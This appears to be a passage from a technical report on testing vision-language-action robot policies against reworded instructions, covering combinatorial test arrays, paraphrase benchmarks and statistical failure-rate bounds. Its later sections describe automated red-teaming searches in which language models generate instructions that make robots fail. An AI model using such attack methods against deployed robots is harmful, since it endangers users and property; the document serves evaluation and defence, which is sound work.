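|---|---|
| Opening (5) | 0 nothing, 1 "please", 2 "can you", 3 "could you", 4 "I'd like you to" |
| Verb (8) | 0 put, 1 place, 2 set, 3 lay, 4 move, 5 transfer, 6 deposit, 7 get |
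| Object name (6) | 0 carrot, 1 orange carrot, 2 vegetable, 3 root vegetable, 4 veggie, 5 orange thing |
| Destination name (5) | 0 plate, 1 dish, 2 dinner plate, 3 white plate, 4 round plate |
| Word order (4) | 0 plain, 1 destination first, 2 object first, 3 two steps ("take the carrot and put it onto the plate") |

These values combine into 5 × 8 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 4,800 sentences. The earlier model gave 7,200 phrasings. This one has more verbs and names, but it has no endings and always uses "onto".

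Any test set that covers all pairs needs at least 48 sentences, because there are 8 × 6 = 48 pairs of a verb and an object name, and each sentence contains only one of them. For the same reason, covering all triples takes at least 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 sentences. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the minimum for covering all combinations of t parameters is the product of the t largest numbers of values per parameter. Many arrays have to be larger than this minimum, but the kitchen model needs no extra tests.

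### Building the array

The developers start by writing one test for each of the 48 pairs of a verb v and an object name o. They then fill in the other three factors from the numbers of those two:

opening = (v + o) mod 5

destination = (v + 2o) mod 5

word order = (v + 3o) mod 5

"Mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5. For "lay" (3) and "orange carrot" (1), the formulas give opening 4, destination 0 and word order 1, so the test is "onto the plate, I'd like you to lay the orange carrot". Nine of the tests get word order 4, which doesn't exist, so the developers can choose any order for those.

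For any one verb, each formula produces every remainder once as the object name goes from 0 to 4, so the verb appears with every opening, destination and word order. The same is true for any one object name as the verb changes. For opening a and destination b, setting o to (b − a) mod 5 and v to (2a − b) mod 5 gives a test that contains both, and similar solutions exist for the other pairs. The 48 tests therefore cover all 309 pairs of values in the model. If the developers drew 48 of the 4,800 sentences at random, they would miss about 70 of those pairs on average.

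A set of 240 tests covers all 1,682 triples, with one test for each combination of verb (v), object name (o) and opening (p). Each test uses destination (v + o + p) mod 5 and word order (v + 2o + 3p) mod 5.

Larger models rarely have such neat formulas, so testers use software to search for small arrays. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs and ten values for each. Covering every pair of values takes at least 100 tests, and one program found an array of 180. They estimate that covering every combination of four values might take 20,000 tests. The number of tests grows quickly with t but only logarithmically with the number of factors, so adding a factor usually requires few extra tests.

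If each of the kitchen robot's 20 tasks has a model of this size, covering all pairs takes 960 of the 3,000 simulated trials in the budget. Covering all triples would take 4,800, so the developers could do that for only 12 tasks.

### Excluding combinations that make no sense

Some combinations in a factor model aren't valid phrasings. "The orange thing" is ambiguous if an orange is lying next to the carrot. The developers might also decide that nobody would say "onto the plate, I'd like you to lay the orange carrot" and exclude "I'd like you to" when the destination comes first.

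They can't delete the sentence from the array because it is the only test that combines "lay" with "orange carrot". They can change its word order to the plain one, then restore the pairs this removes by using three of the nine tests whose order can be chosen freely. The array still has 48 tests. Serra and colleagues note that, in general, finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method is fast in every case.

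Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing*, distinguish hard constraints, which exclude combinations that are impossible to run, from soft ones, which exclude combinations that testers consider not worth trying. Constraints can together rule out a combination that nobody listed. In their example, if a word processor can't apply superscript and subscript to the same character, and bold text must be superscript, then bold subscript is impossible. Only 32% of the studies they found on generating combinatorial tests handled constraints.

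Wu and colleagues warn that a program may still run an invalid test and produce a result that is hard to distinguish from a real failure. This will usually happen with a robot, because it moves its arm whatever the instruction says. But excluding too many combinations is also a mistake, since people do say odd things. Every exclusion narrows the claim, so the developers should publish a list of what they excluded.

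### Covering the rules of a grammar

A factor model has a fixed number of slots. A grammar is more flexible because its rules can refer to each other and to themselves:

request → opening + command

command → verb + thing + "onto" + thing

thing → "the" + noun, or thing + "next to" + thing

The last rule can apply to its own output, as in "the carrot next to the bowl next to the sink", so these few rules generate an unlimited number of sentences.

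The simplest goal is to use every rule in at least one test. If each of the 28 values in the carrot model counts as a rule, eight sentences are enough, because no slot has more than eight values. But eight sentences leave most combinations of values untested, and the effect of a word such as "purple" can depend on the rest of the request. A stricter goal is to use each rule inside every other rule that can contain it, such as "next to" in both the object and the destination. Testers can also require nesting to a certain depth, but any finite set of tests has a longest sentence, and the results don't prove anything about longer ones.

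### What a full set of passes proves

If an array covers all combinations of t values and every test passes, then no combination of t or fewer modelled values causes a failure every time it occurs. This is because any such combination would appear in at least one test, and that test would have failed.

In the 48-test array, each pair of a verb and an object name appears only once, so the array is sure to catch a problem pair only if the robot fails on it every time. If the robot fails on a pair half the time, the test will miss the problem half the time. *Combinatorial Testing*, a reference chapter, defines covering arrays so that testers can require each combination to appear several times. With five appearances, a pair that causes failure half the time goes undetected only 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), but the test set grows to 240. A pair that causes failure 20% of the time needs 14 appearances,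 or 672 tests, for a 95% chance of detection.

The result also applies only to the factors the developers modelled and varied. If the carrot was on the left in every test, the passes don't rule out a pair of words that makes the robot fail only when the carrot is on the right. The developers can add the carrot's position as another factor, but they can't add factors they haven't thought of.

Even if the robot always responds to a sentence in the same way, 48 passes give no upper bound on its failure rate. In the array above, "put" and "carrot" occur together only in the test without an opening. A robot that always fails on "please put the carrot…" will therefore pass all 48 tests. If users say "please" 20% of the time, "put" 60% and "carrot" 90%, independently, that robot fails on 10.8% of requests. Developers who applied the formula for random trials to the 48 passes would report a bound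 of 6%.

By contrast, 48 random requests from those users would reveal this robot's fault 99.6% of the time. Random samples are good at finding common failures, while covering arrays are good at finding failures in rare pairs. The developers can run both in simulation, but only the random trials count towards the bound.

### How many conditions software faults need

If no failure depends on more than t factors, then covering all combinations of t values is as good as testing every sentence. Researchers at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have studied how large t has to be for ordinary software. In their 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues count the conditions needed to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only on high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the count is two.

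They brought together evidence from several kinds of software:

| Software | Failures that one or two conditions trigger | Most conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices | 97% of 109 | 4 |
| A web browser and a web server | More than 70% | 6 |
| A NASA system for scientific data | 93% of 329 | No more than 6 |

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that a single condition was enough to trigger 67% of failures in the NASA system, and three or fewer were enough to trigger 98%. They warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more, too many for critical software. NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six values. For the carrot task, covering combinations of four would take at least 1,200 tests, and covering all five factors would take the full 4,800.

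Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of an AI planner that ran a NASA spacecraft without human help. Testing pairs of inputs exposed over 80% of two kinds of planning fault but only about half of the faults in the planner's engine and interface. The study didn't examine larger combinations.

In the medical study, only 109 of the 342 recall reports contained enough detail to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions would rarely occur and would be hard to explain, so it would probably be missing from these counts. Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes the approach as "effectively exhaustive" but adds that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

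### Whether the pattern holds for learned policies

Failures in ordinary software involve few factors, plausibly because programmers write branches such as "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300", and few branches test more than a handful of conditions. A VLA has no such branches for language. Every word passes through billions of learned parameters and can affect every movement, so nothing in the design limits a failure to six factors.

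Kuhn and colleagues also restrict their claim to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and whose inputs have few possible values. A robot doesn't meet the first condition, because each movement changes the next image it receives. When inputs have many values, testers normally group those that should behave alike and test one from each group. The difference in results between "stove" and "hot plate" shows that synonyms can't be grouped this way. The array covers only the eight verbs on the list, and a ninth verb could fail in every combination.

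However, some evidence suggests that rewording has a similar effect across tasks, so it may be possible to learn about many sentences from a few. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) used eight tasks to identify 32 directions in which rewording shifted the internal signals of VLA-Adapter, a small VLA. When they removed these shifts while the model performed two other tasks, success on reworded instructions rose from 55% to 90%. But this result comes from 20 trials of one model, and the 32 directions don't correspond to 32 words or to any particular t.

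When a sentence fails repeatedly, the kitchen robot's developers could change one value at a time back to the standard wording to find the smallest set of unusual values that still causes the failure. Covering pairs is a sensible use of trials if most failures found in random sentences come down to one or two values, but not if many need four or five. The result may also depend on how high a failure rate the developers count as failing.

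### A grid of rewordings for robots

*LIBERO-Para*, published in March 2026, comes closest in robotics to this kind of systematic coverage. It uses the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, which a robot can't tell apart without the instruction. LIBERO-Para's grid has four rows for the object and 11 columns for the action.

An instruction can keep the object's original name, add a description ("kitchen stove"), use a common synonym ("range") or use a substitute that makes sense in context ("cooking surface"). It can also keep the original wording for the action or change it in one of ten ways. Three of these change or add a word, as in "carefully turn on the stove". Two restructure the sentence. The other five make the request indirect, for example by stating a need, asking permission or dropping a hint. Combining the 4 object options with the 11 action options gives 44 combinations, or 43 types of rewording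 once the original instruction is excluded.

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the object and action changes separately, check them, merge them and check the results. This produced 4,092 instructions, or roughly 100 of each type. Fifteen people then judged a random sample of 205. A majority accepted 204, and at least 12 people accepted 183. Most of the disputed instructions were indirect. For example, "Is the range hot yet?" is supposed to make the robot switch on the stove, but a competent listener might just answer the question.

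The researchers ran every instruction with five random seeds on seven model configurations, for about 143,000 trials in total:

| Model | Original instructions | Reworded | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal only | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 |
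| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 |
| π0.5 with its vision-language part frozen in fine-tuning | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 |

Object names mattered most. Replacing the object's name in an instruction lowered success by 20 to 51 points. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks didn't reduce this gap, probably because the training instructions always used the same name for each object. An object can also have many names, but a robot can do only a few things with it, so a model can often guess the action. Indirect requests lowered success too, from an average of 82.7% when the action wording stayed the same to about 48% for questions and hints. When a hint was combined with a common synonym for the object, success fell to 30%.

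The grid covers every pair of an object change and an action change, but it allows only one object change and one action change at a time. For example, it never replaces the verb with a synonym and also adds an adverb, or restructures a sentence and also makes it indirect. The 13 kinds of change form 78 pairs, and the grid contains 30 of them. Some of the other 48 are impossible, but many would be ordinary English. *LIBERO-Para* leaves these combinations to future work and suggests that they may be harder.

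The losses also do not measure how often robots would fail in use, which depends on how users word their requests. About 52% of the instructions replace the object's name, and 47% are indirect. The results for OpenVLA-OFT trained on Goal imply success rates of about 90% with the original name and 41% with a replacement. If users replaced the name in only 10% of requests, and nothing else changed, the model's failure rate would be about 15% instead of 35%.

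The results have held up in a later study, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which ran six models on the same instructions. Two of the models were also in the original study, and both scored within 0.3 points of their earlier results. The six models averaged between 96.5% and 98.1% on the standard LIBERO tasks, but on *LIBERO-Para* they ranged from 51.2% for FastWAM, a world-action model, to 82.2% for UnifoLM-VLA-0. Wang and colleagues consider only three of the six evaluations faithful enough to the official procedure for strict comparison. The *LIBERO-Para* scores in those three ranged from 51.2% to 74.3%, still a far wider spread than on the standard tasks.

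Other models do much worse. Yin and Zhang measured 4.5% for SmolVLA, a compact model that succeeded 72% of the time with the original instructions. They raised the 4.5% to 49% by adding a separate language component and retraining the part that produces movements, without using any reworded instructions.

### Whether coverage predicts failures

Coverage is useful only if test sets with higher coverage find more failures. Qin and colleagues tested this on ordinary software by comparing 295,624 test sets in 32 test scenarios from open-source projects. They found that the share of value combinations a test set covered predicted how well it detected faults.

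There is less evidence for learned systems. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports a correlation between coverage and test error, contrary to earlier criticism, but its demonstration uses a network that classifies handwritten digits. NIST argues that input coverage may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system has been tested enough, because measures based on program code don't apply to many AI components. This argument supports measuring coverage, but it doesn't show that high coverage makes a robot reliable.

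For robots, the type of coverage seems to matter as much as the amount. *LIBERO-Plus* also includes a test of reworded instructions, and Wang and colleagues ran their six models on both that test and *LIBERO-Para*. Success averaged 84% on *LIBERO-Plus* and 71% on *LIBERO-Para*, and the models' rankings agreed only moderately. Cosmos Policy, for example, came second on one and fifth on the other. The choice of test could therefore change which model a developer picks.

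*LIBERO-Para* also measured how far each rewording was from the original by comparing their main words and grammatical structure. For all seven configurations, more distant types of rewording tended to have lower success rates, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.88. A test set that includes distant rewordings should therefore reveal more failures than one of the same size that stays close to the original. This trend is across averages, though, and a single edit can still change the success rate substantially.

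A newer measure uses a language model to judge coverage. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, developed it for programs that AI writes from a description in ordinary language. They split the description into separate requirements and ask which of these a set of tests checks. To find out, they measure how surprising a test is to a language model that has read the description. They then make the model pay more attention to one requirement and measure again. If H is the surprise, calculated as the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns, a test T covers requirement Rᵢ when

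H(T, with attention on Rᵢ) − H(T) < τ,

where τ is a threshold at or slightly below zero. In other words, thinking about the requirement makes the test more expected. In practice, they simplify the calculation by asking the model whether the test follows from the description and using the probability of a yes. The prompt coverage of a test set is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

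Test sets with higher prompt coverage found more faults, even when they had the same number of tests. Tambon and colleagues also asked a language model to write additional tests for programs with known faults. When they showed the model which requirements were not yet covered, its tests detected 49% of the faults on one benchmark and 57% on another. When they showed it which lines of code were not yet covered, its tests detected 18% and 24%. A program may omit a requirement, and code coverage can't detect the omission because there are no lines of code to cover.

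This method could help developers check that they have tested every part of a long request, such as "put the carrot on the plate, then switch on the stove". It is much less useful for testing different wordings. "Switch on the stove" and "switch on the hot plate" express the same requirement, so testing either would probably count as covering both, even though π0.5 performs very differently on them. The method also needs a language model whose attention testers can control, and Tambon and colleagues tried it only on short Python programs.

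None of these studies shows that covering pairs of words finds more robot failures than random testing does. The kitchen robot's developers can easily check this in simulation. For a few tasks, they could run the 48 sentences from the array and 48 drawn at random from the same 4,800, then compare how many different failing combinations each set reveals.

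## Searching for failing phrasings and correcting for the search

A covering array fixes every test before the first trial. An automated search instead uses the results so far to choose the next phrasing, so it can find phrasings that make the robot fail in fewer trials. Engineers call this kind of attack red teaming. The search gives developers failures to study and fix, but its phrasings aren't a random sample of users' requests, so the bounds for random samples don't apply.

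### How an automated search works

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, applied the method to robots that follow instructions. They gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model, a picture of the scene and a terse task name such as "turn_off_light", and asked it for a list of challenging instructions. They then ran the robot on each instruction in simulation and added the instructions it failed to the next prompt as examples, so that GPT-4o would write more like them. They repeated this process over several rounds.

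A loop like this can settle on one trick and repeat it. To prevent that, the researchers had GPT-4o write five lists in each round and ran only the most varied one. They measured variety with embeddings, which are strings of numbers that a network assigns to sentences so that similar sentences get similar numbers. The further apart a list's embeddings are on average, the more varied it is. The whole search tries to make

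R(c₁) + … + R(c_N) − Div(c₁, …, c_N)

as small as possible, where R(c) is the robot's success rate on instruction c and Div is the variety of the list.

The main target was 3D-Diffuser, a robot controller with about 200 million parameters. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 27 tasks, it succeeded in about 90% of trials with the benchmark's own instructions and in 53% with the generated ones. On RLBench, which has 18 tasks, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a Coke can fell from 76% to 31%.

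The two largest drops, on RLBench and OpenVLA, occurred without the feedback loop. The researchers ran GPT-4o only once for these because the first list was already hard enough. RLBench's training instructions follow templates, and Karnik and colleagues suspect that this left the robot unprepared for more varied sentences. Even on CALVIN, success fell to 67% when GPT-4o only reworded the benchmark's instructions.

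Some of the failures may also come from invalid phrasings, since the researchers relied on the prompt to keep GPT-4o to the task. Their worst results include "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" under the task "push_into_drawer", but elsewhere they treat the same instruction as a request to open the drawer.

### Newer searches and newer robots

*Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, stronger search that uses reinforcement learning to train the instruction generator, rewarding it when its instructions make the robot fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to converge on a few repetitive attacks, so the researchers designed theirs to keep producing varied ones. In tests on π0 and OpenVLA, the average success rate fell from 93.33% to 5.85%.

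Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation…*, take another approach to variety. Their method, Q-DIG, keeps an archive with one place for each of eight styles, such as slang, rare vocabulary or needless step-by-step detail. In each round, GPT-4o rewrites a phrasing from the archive in a chosen style. The new phrasing takes over its style's place if it scores higher than the current holder. The score is

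success rate × failure rate,

which is highest for a phrasing that fails half the time and zero for one that always fails. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score because a phrasing that always fails may not be a realistic request for the task at all. The drawback is that the search undervalues some of the worst valid phrasings. "Switch on the hot plate", on which π0.5 succeeded 2% of the time, would get only 8% of the maximum score.

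They compared their search with Embodied Red Teaming and with plain rewording on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal. The failure rates below come from 50 trials of each phrasing, with two phrasings per task in every row but the first:

| Source of the phrasings | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 2.6% | 3.2% | 23.0% |
| Plain rewording | 9.7% | 9.3% | 71.8% |
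| Embodied Red Teaming | 33.8% | 37.7% | 81.9% |
| Q-DIG | 36.1% | 32.5% | 66.3% |

OpenVLA failed on 69% of Embodied Red Teaming's instructions in 2024, and its successor OpenVLA-OFT failed on 34% here. The drop may not reflect progress, because the tasks and the number of search rounds differ. A better attacker will produce a higher failure rate against the same robot, so the 94% that Tong and colleagues report doesn't show that robots have become worse. π0.5 seems harder to attack than the others, because Srikanth and colleagues had to double the number of search rounds for it.

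### Why the share of failures isn't a failure rate

In the table, π0.5 fails between 3% and 38% of the time, depending on who or what wrote the phrasings. Let f(x) be the probability that the robot fails on phrasing x, p(x) the share of users' requests with that phrasing, and s(x) the share of the search's trials with it. The failure rate in use is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all phrasings. The failure rate in the search is, on average, the sum of s(x)f(x). The search is designed to make s(x) large where f(x) is large, so its failure rate can be far higher than the rate in use. If the kitchen robot always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest, a search that runs 80% of its trials on that 1% will have an 80% failure rate.

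A count of failing phrasings also depends on search effort, because a longer search finds more of them. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026), which searches for troublesome scenes instead of phrasings, therefore allows each method it compares 3,200 simulated trials. This makes the comparison fair, but the counts still aren't failure rates. Searching also distorts estimates of how much remains unseen, because they rely on random sampling too.

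Chance also adds bias. Suppose the kitchen robot fails 10% of the time on every phrasing, and a search tries 300 phrasings five times each. Two or three phrasings will probably fail at least three times out of five, and the developers will believe they have found phrasings with failure rates of 60% or more. They need to run new trials of any phrasing the search picks out before judging it, as Watts and Cui did with their best phrasings.

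New trials of a selected phrasing give a fair estimate for that phrasing only. They don't show how often users will say it.

### What an empty search leaves open

If a search finds no failures, the robot may be reliable, or the search may have missed the phrasings that make it fail. Suppose the generator always writes full sentences, while 20% of users' requests are fragments such as "carrot, plate". A robot that fails on every fragment but handles every full sentence will pass 3,000 search trials without a failure. Developers who put those trials into the formula for random samples would report a failure rate of at most 0.1%, when the true rate for users is 20%.

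Real search methods miss many styles of phrasing. Srikanth and colleagues had a language model sort each method's phrasings on LIBERO into their eight styles. Embodied Red Teaming covered 33% of the styles, plain rewording 36% and Q-DIG 97%. The comparison favours Q-DIG because it targets those eight styles, but it doesn't target any others, so it can leave gaps too. *SABER* (2026) describes an AI agent that attacks a robot by repeatedly editing the original instruction. Such a search will probably find words the robot is sensitive to but seldom reach a phrasing like "I want to clear the table".

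Developers could measure how good a search is by planting faults. They would train copies of the robot to fail on phrasings that the search team doesn't know, then count how many the team finds. If the team finds 18 of 20, then finding none in the real robot is stronger evidence that it has few or no such faults. But the result applies only to faults like the planted ones, and it gives no upper bound on the failure rate.

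### Searching first, then testing on fresh requests

The simplest sound design keeps the search separate from the measurement. The kitchen robot's developers could use their simulated trials to search for failures, have people check that the phrasings are valid, and fix what they can. Then they would stop changing the robot, draw 300 new requests at random from the distribution of users' requests, and run one physical trial of each. The Clopper-Pearson bound from those 300 trials is valid however the developers searched, because each new trial fails with probability equal to the final robot's failure rate.

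Searching in simulation is worthwhile only if the failures carry over to the physical robot. In a small test by Srikanth and colleagues, they mostly did. A robot arm had to push a Coke can, with ten trials per phrasing:

| Phrasing | Successes in simulation | Successes on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 |
| Searched phrasing 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Searched phrasing 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Searched phrasing 3 | 4 | 5 |
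| Searched phrasing 4 | 10 | 10 |

After the researchers retrained the robot on other phrasings from the search, its success on the first phrasing rose from zero to seven out of ten.

Repairs of this kind are the main reason to run a fresh test. When the researchers retrained OpenVLA-OFT on Q-DIG's phrasings, its failure rate on new phrasings from Q-DIG fell from 36% to 11%. The rate stayed near 33% on phrasings from Embodied Red Teaming, and it rose from 10% to 15% on plain rewordings and from 3% to 6% on the original instructions. Most of these groups had only 20 phrasings, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. But developers who repeated only their own search would have seen a large improvement and missed any harm to ordinary requests.

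The fresh sample has to include phrasings the search already exposed. If users say "hot plate" in 2% of requests and the developers leave those requests out because the fault is "known", their bound covers only the other 98%. They also can't reuse the sample after another repair. Suppose three of the 300 requests fail, the developers retrain the robot on those three, and all 300 then succeed. The robot may have learned three sentences without improving on the rest, so the 1% bound from 300 clean trials doesn't apply. To allow for a second attempt, the developers can plan two separate samples of 150 and allow each test half of the 5% error. A test without failures then gives a bound of 2.4%.

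### Reweighting trials from a search

Importance sampling is a way to estimate the failure rate in use from trials that deliberately favour troublesome phrasings. Let q(x) be the probability with which the developers test phrasing x. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the developers' own tests, with each failure multiplied by the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The developers draw n phrasings from q, add up the weights of the trials that fail, and divide by n. On average, the result equals the failure rate in use, provided that q(x) is above zero for every phrasing that users might say and the robot might fail on.

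The variance shows when reweighting helps. For one trial, it is

Σ p(x) w(x) f(x) − F²,

where F is the failure rate. In ordinary random sampling, every weight is 1 and the variance is F − F². If all the failures come from phrasings with a weight of 0.02, the variance is about 50 times smaller, so the developers can reach the same precision with about a fiftieth of the trials. But if the failures come from phrasings with a weight of 19, the variance is about 19 times larger.

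Weights of that size can easily occur. Suppose a program builds each request from five independent choices and uses the common option for each one 90% of the time. To test more unusual wordings, the developers lower each 90% to 50%. The sentence with all five common options makes up 59% of requests (0.9⁵) but only 3% of the tests (0.5⁵), so its weight is 18.9. It will appear about nine times in 300 trials, and if the gripper slips in one of them, that failure will add 6.3 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

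### A rare group with half the tests

Stratified weighting is a simpler version in which developers sort requests into groups, test a fixed number from each and weight each group's failure rate by its share of use. Suppose 1% of requests to the kitchen robot use nicknames for objects, as in "stick the veggie on the dish", and its developers suspect that it handles these requests badly. They draw 150 of their 300 tests at random from users' nickname requests and the other 150 from all remaining requests. The robot fails on 15 nickname requests and on none of the others.

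The raw failure rate is 15/300, or 5%. The weighted rate is

0.01 × 15/150 + 0.99 × 0/150 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. This is the better estimate of what users will experience, by a factor of 50.

The upper bound is far higher. With 150 clean trials, the developers can rule out only failure rates above 2.0% for the ordinary requests, which make up 99% of use. To bound the total, they can divide the 5% error between the groups, for example 4.5% for the ordinary requests and 0.5% for the nicknames. The bounds are then 2.05% and 18%, and the bound on the overall failure rate is

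0.99 × 2.05% + 0.01 × 18% ≈ 2.2%.

Three hundred random requests without a failure would have given an upper bound of 1.0% on the failure rate. The developers have learned a lot about nicknames, but it took 150 tests that would otherwise have gone almost entirely to ordinary requests.

The usual standard error hides this problem because it is calculated from the spread of results within each group, and the ordinary group has no spread because nothing failed. The usual 95% upper bound, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, is 0.14%. Yet a robot that fails on 1% of ordinary requests has a 22% chance of completing 150 of them without a failure, and its true overall failure rate would be 1.1%. Reweighting makes an estimate more precise when developers already know where the failures are, but a safety bound depends mostly on where undiscovered failures might be.

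### Keeping ordinary requests in the mix

A mixture avoids very large weights. The developers draw a fraction λ of their tests from users' requests and the rest from the search, so that

q(x) = λp(x) + (1 − λ)s(x).

Since q(x) is at least λp(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. With half the tests drawn from ordinary use, the sentence whose weight was 18.9 now has a weight of 1.9. The search probabilities s(x) can change after every trial, as long as the developers calculate each weight from the probabilities they used to draw that phrasing.

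A mixture also gives a simple bound. If the failure rate in use is F and a share λ of the tests are ordinary requests, each test from the mixture fails with probability at least λF, so dividing a bound for the mixture by λ gives a bound for F. After 300 mixed trials without a failure, the bound is 2.0% if half were ordinary requests and 1.1% if 90% were. Using 30 of the 300 trials for suspicious phrasings raises the bound by only about a tenth of a percentage point compared with testing only ordinary requests.

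This bound rises quickly if some of the searched phrasings fail. The developers can avoid that by deciding in advance to base the bound only on the ordinary trials. If all 270 ordinary trials succeed, the bound is still 1.1%, whatever happens in the 30 searched trials. The developers can use those 30 to find faults, and they don't need to know how the search chose the phrasings.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

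Importance sampling requires p(x) for every phrasing that fails, but nobody knows p(x) for real users. In the survey by Watts and Cui, 363 of 392 phrasings were different. Estimating probabilities from these counts would give almost every phrasing on the list the same probability and every other phrasing a probability of zero. A language model can assign a probability to any sentence, but its errors multiply from word to word. If it underestimates the probability of each word in an eight-word sentence by 20%, its probability for the whole sentence is too low by a factor of six, which makes the importance weight too low by the same factor.

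The probabilities under the search, q(x), can be just as hard to find. In Embodied Red Teaming, GPT-4o writes five lists, a program discards four, and the prompt changes after every round. To calculate the probability that a phrasing gets a trial, the developers would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways this could happen.

A phrasing can also sound natural but be rare. Srikanth and colleagues asked 40 people to rank instructions by how human-like they seemed. Q-DIG's instructions had the best average rank, 1.67, compared with 2.10 for plain rewordings and 2.24 for Embodied Red Teaming's. This suggests that people might use Q-DIG's phrasings, but the rankings don't measure how often they would, so they can't be used to weight the phrasings.

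Groups are easier to weight, because the developers need only each group's share of use. But an error in that share also affects the estimated failure rate. If nicknames make up 3% of requests instead of 1%, the estimate in the kitchen example triples to 0.3%. A survey in which four of 400 requests contain a nickname is consistent with a share as high as 2.3%. The tests within each group must also be a random sample of what users say. If a search picks the 150 nickname requests, their 10% failure rate will probably be too high for the group, and changing the weight of the whole group cannot correct it.

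Importance sampling works as intended when a program generates the requests with known probabilities, though the result then describes only the program's requests.

### Estimating very rare failures

It takes about three million random trials to show that the robot switches on the wrong burner less than once in a million requests. Researchers have tried to estimate probabilities this small in language models with far fewer runs.

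Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token, a word or piece of a word, as its next one. They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text in which each token was independent of the others. To check the estimates, they measured the true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion texts. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

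Two of the methods use importance sampling. One samples a token more often if it tends to raise the target output's score. The other changes the text one token at a time and can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. Both have to find texts that trigger the rare output, so they can fail whenever a search for such texts would.

Another method avoids the search by working with activations, the numbers inside the network. It records the activations for a set of texts, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is right only if the two parts are independent. In these tests, importance sampling did best overall, and both it and the activation method beat ordinary random sampling.

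To use importance sampling on a robot, developers would need a known distribution of requests and a way to calculate how each word affects the chance of failure. One pass through the network determines the outcome in Wu and Hilton's test, but the outcome of a 30-second robot trial with a new action chunk every half second depends on 60 passes and the physics between them. Wu and Hilton's budget of 65,536 single-pass runs is also about 22 times the kitchen robot's 3,000 simulated trials.

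A newer method reaches a rare event in stages. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, start with many sets of activations and score each by how close the target token is to being the model's choice. They discard those below a threshold, copy the survivors and change the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold. Then they raise the threshold and repeat. The probability of the rare event is the product of the shares that survive each stage:

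P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(event | last level).

If half survive each time, 20 stages reach an event with a probability of about one in a million.

On Wu and Hilton's models and texts, the importance-sampling methods often found no trigger for the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate. The staged method was less biased, although its errors varied more between targets. The ranking depended on the scoring, and the recombining method did better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily. A developer making a safety claim might prefer overestimates, but the method is not guaranteed to overestimate on a new model. The staged method assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations and can produce activations that no real text would cause, so Parulekar and Liu treat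 its results as diagnostic evidence and not as certification.

To use staged sampling on a robot, developers would need a score that shows how close a successful trial came to failing. For clumsy placement, the score might be the distance between the carrot and the edge of the plate. Misunderstood instructions may have no such score, since changing one noun can take a robot from always switching on the stove to almost never doing so. Developers would also need a way to make small random changes to a phrasing that keep it valid and preserve the probabilities of users' requests. Object positions are easier to vary gradually than sentences, so the method looks more promising for rare failures caused by the scene.

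Both methods give estimates without a guarantee. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, which is guaranteed to hold if their test for harmful text is correct. They consider the tree of all possible responses to one fixed prompt. The language model gives a probability for each next token, and multiplying these along a branch gives the probability of the whole response. Their program explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. Unexplored branches could only increase this sum, so it never exceeds the true probability of harm, even if the program chooses its branches poorly.

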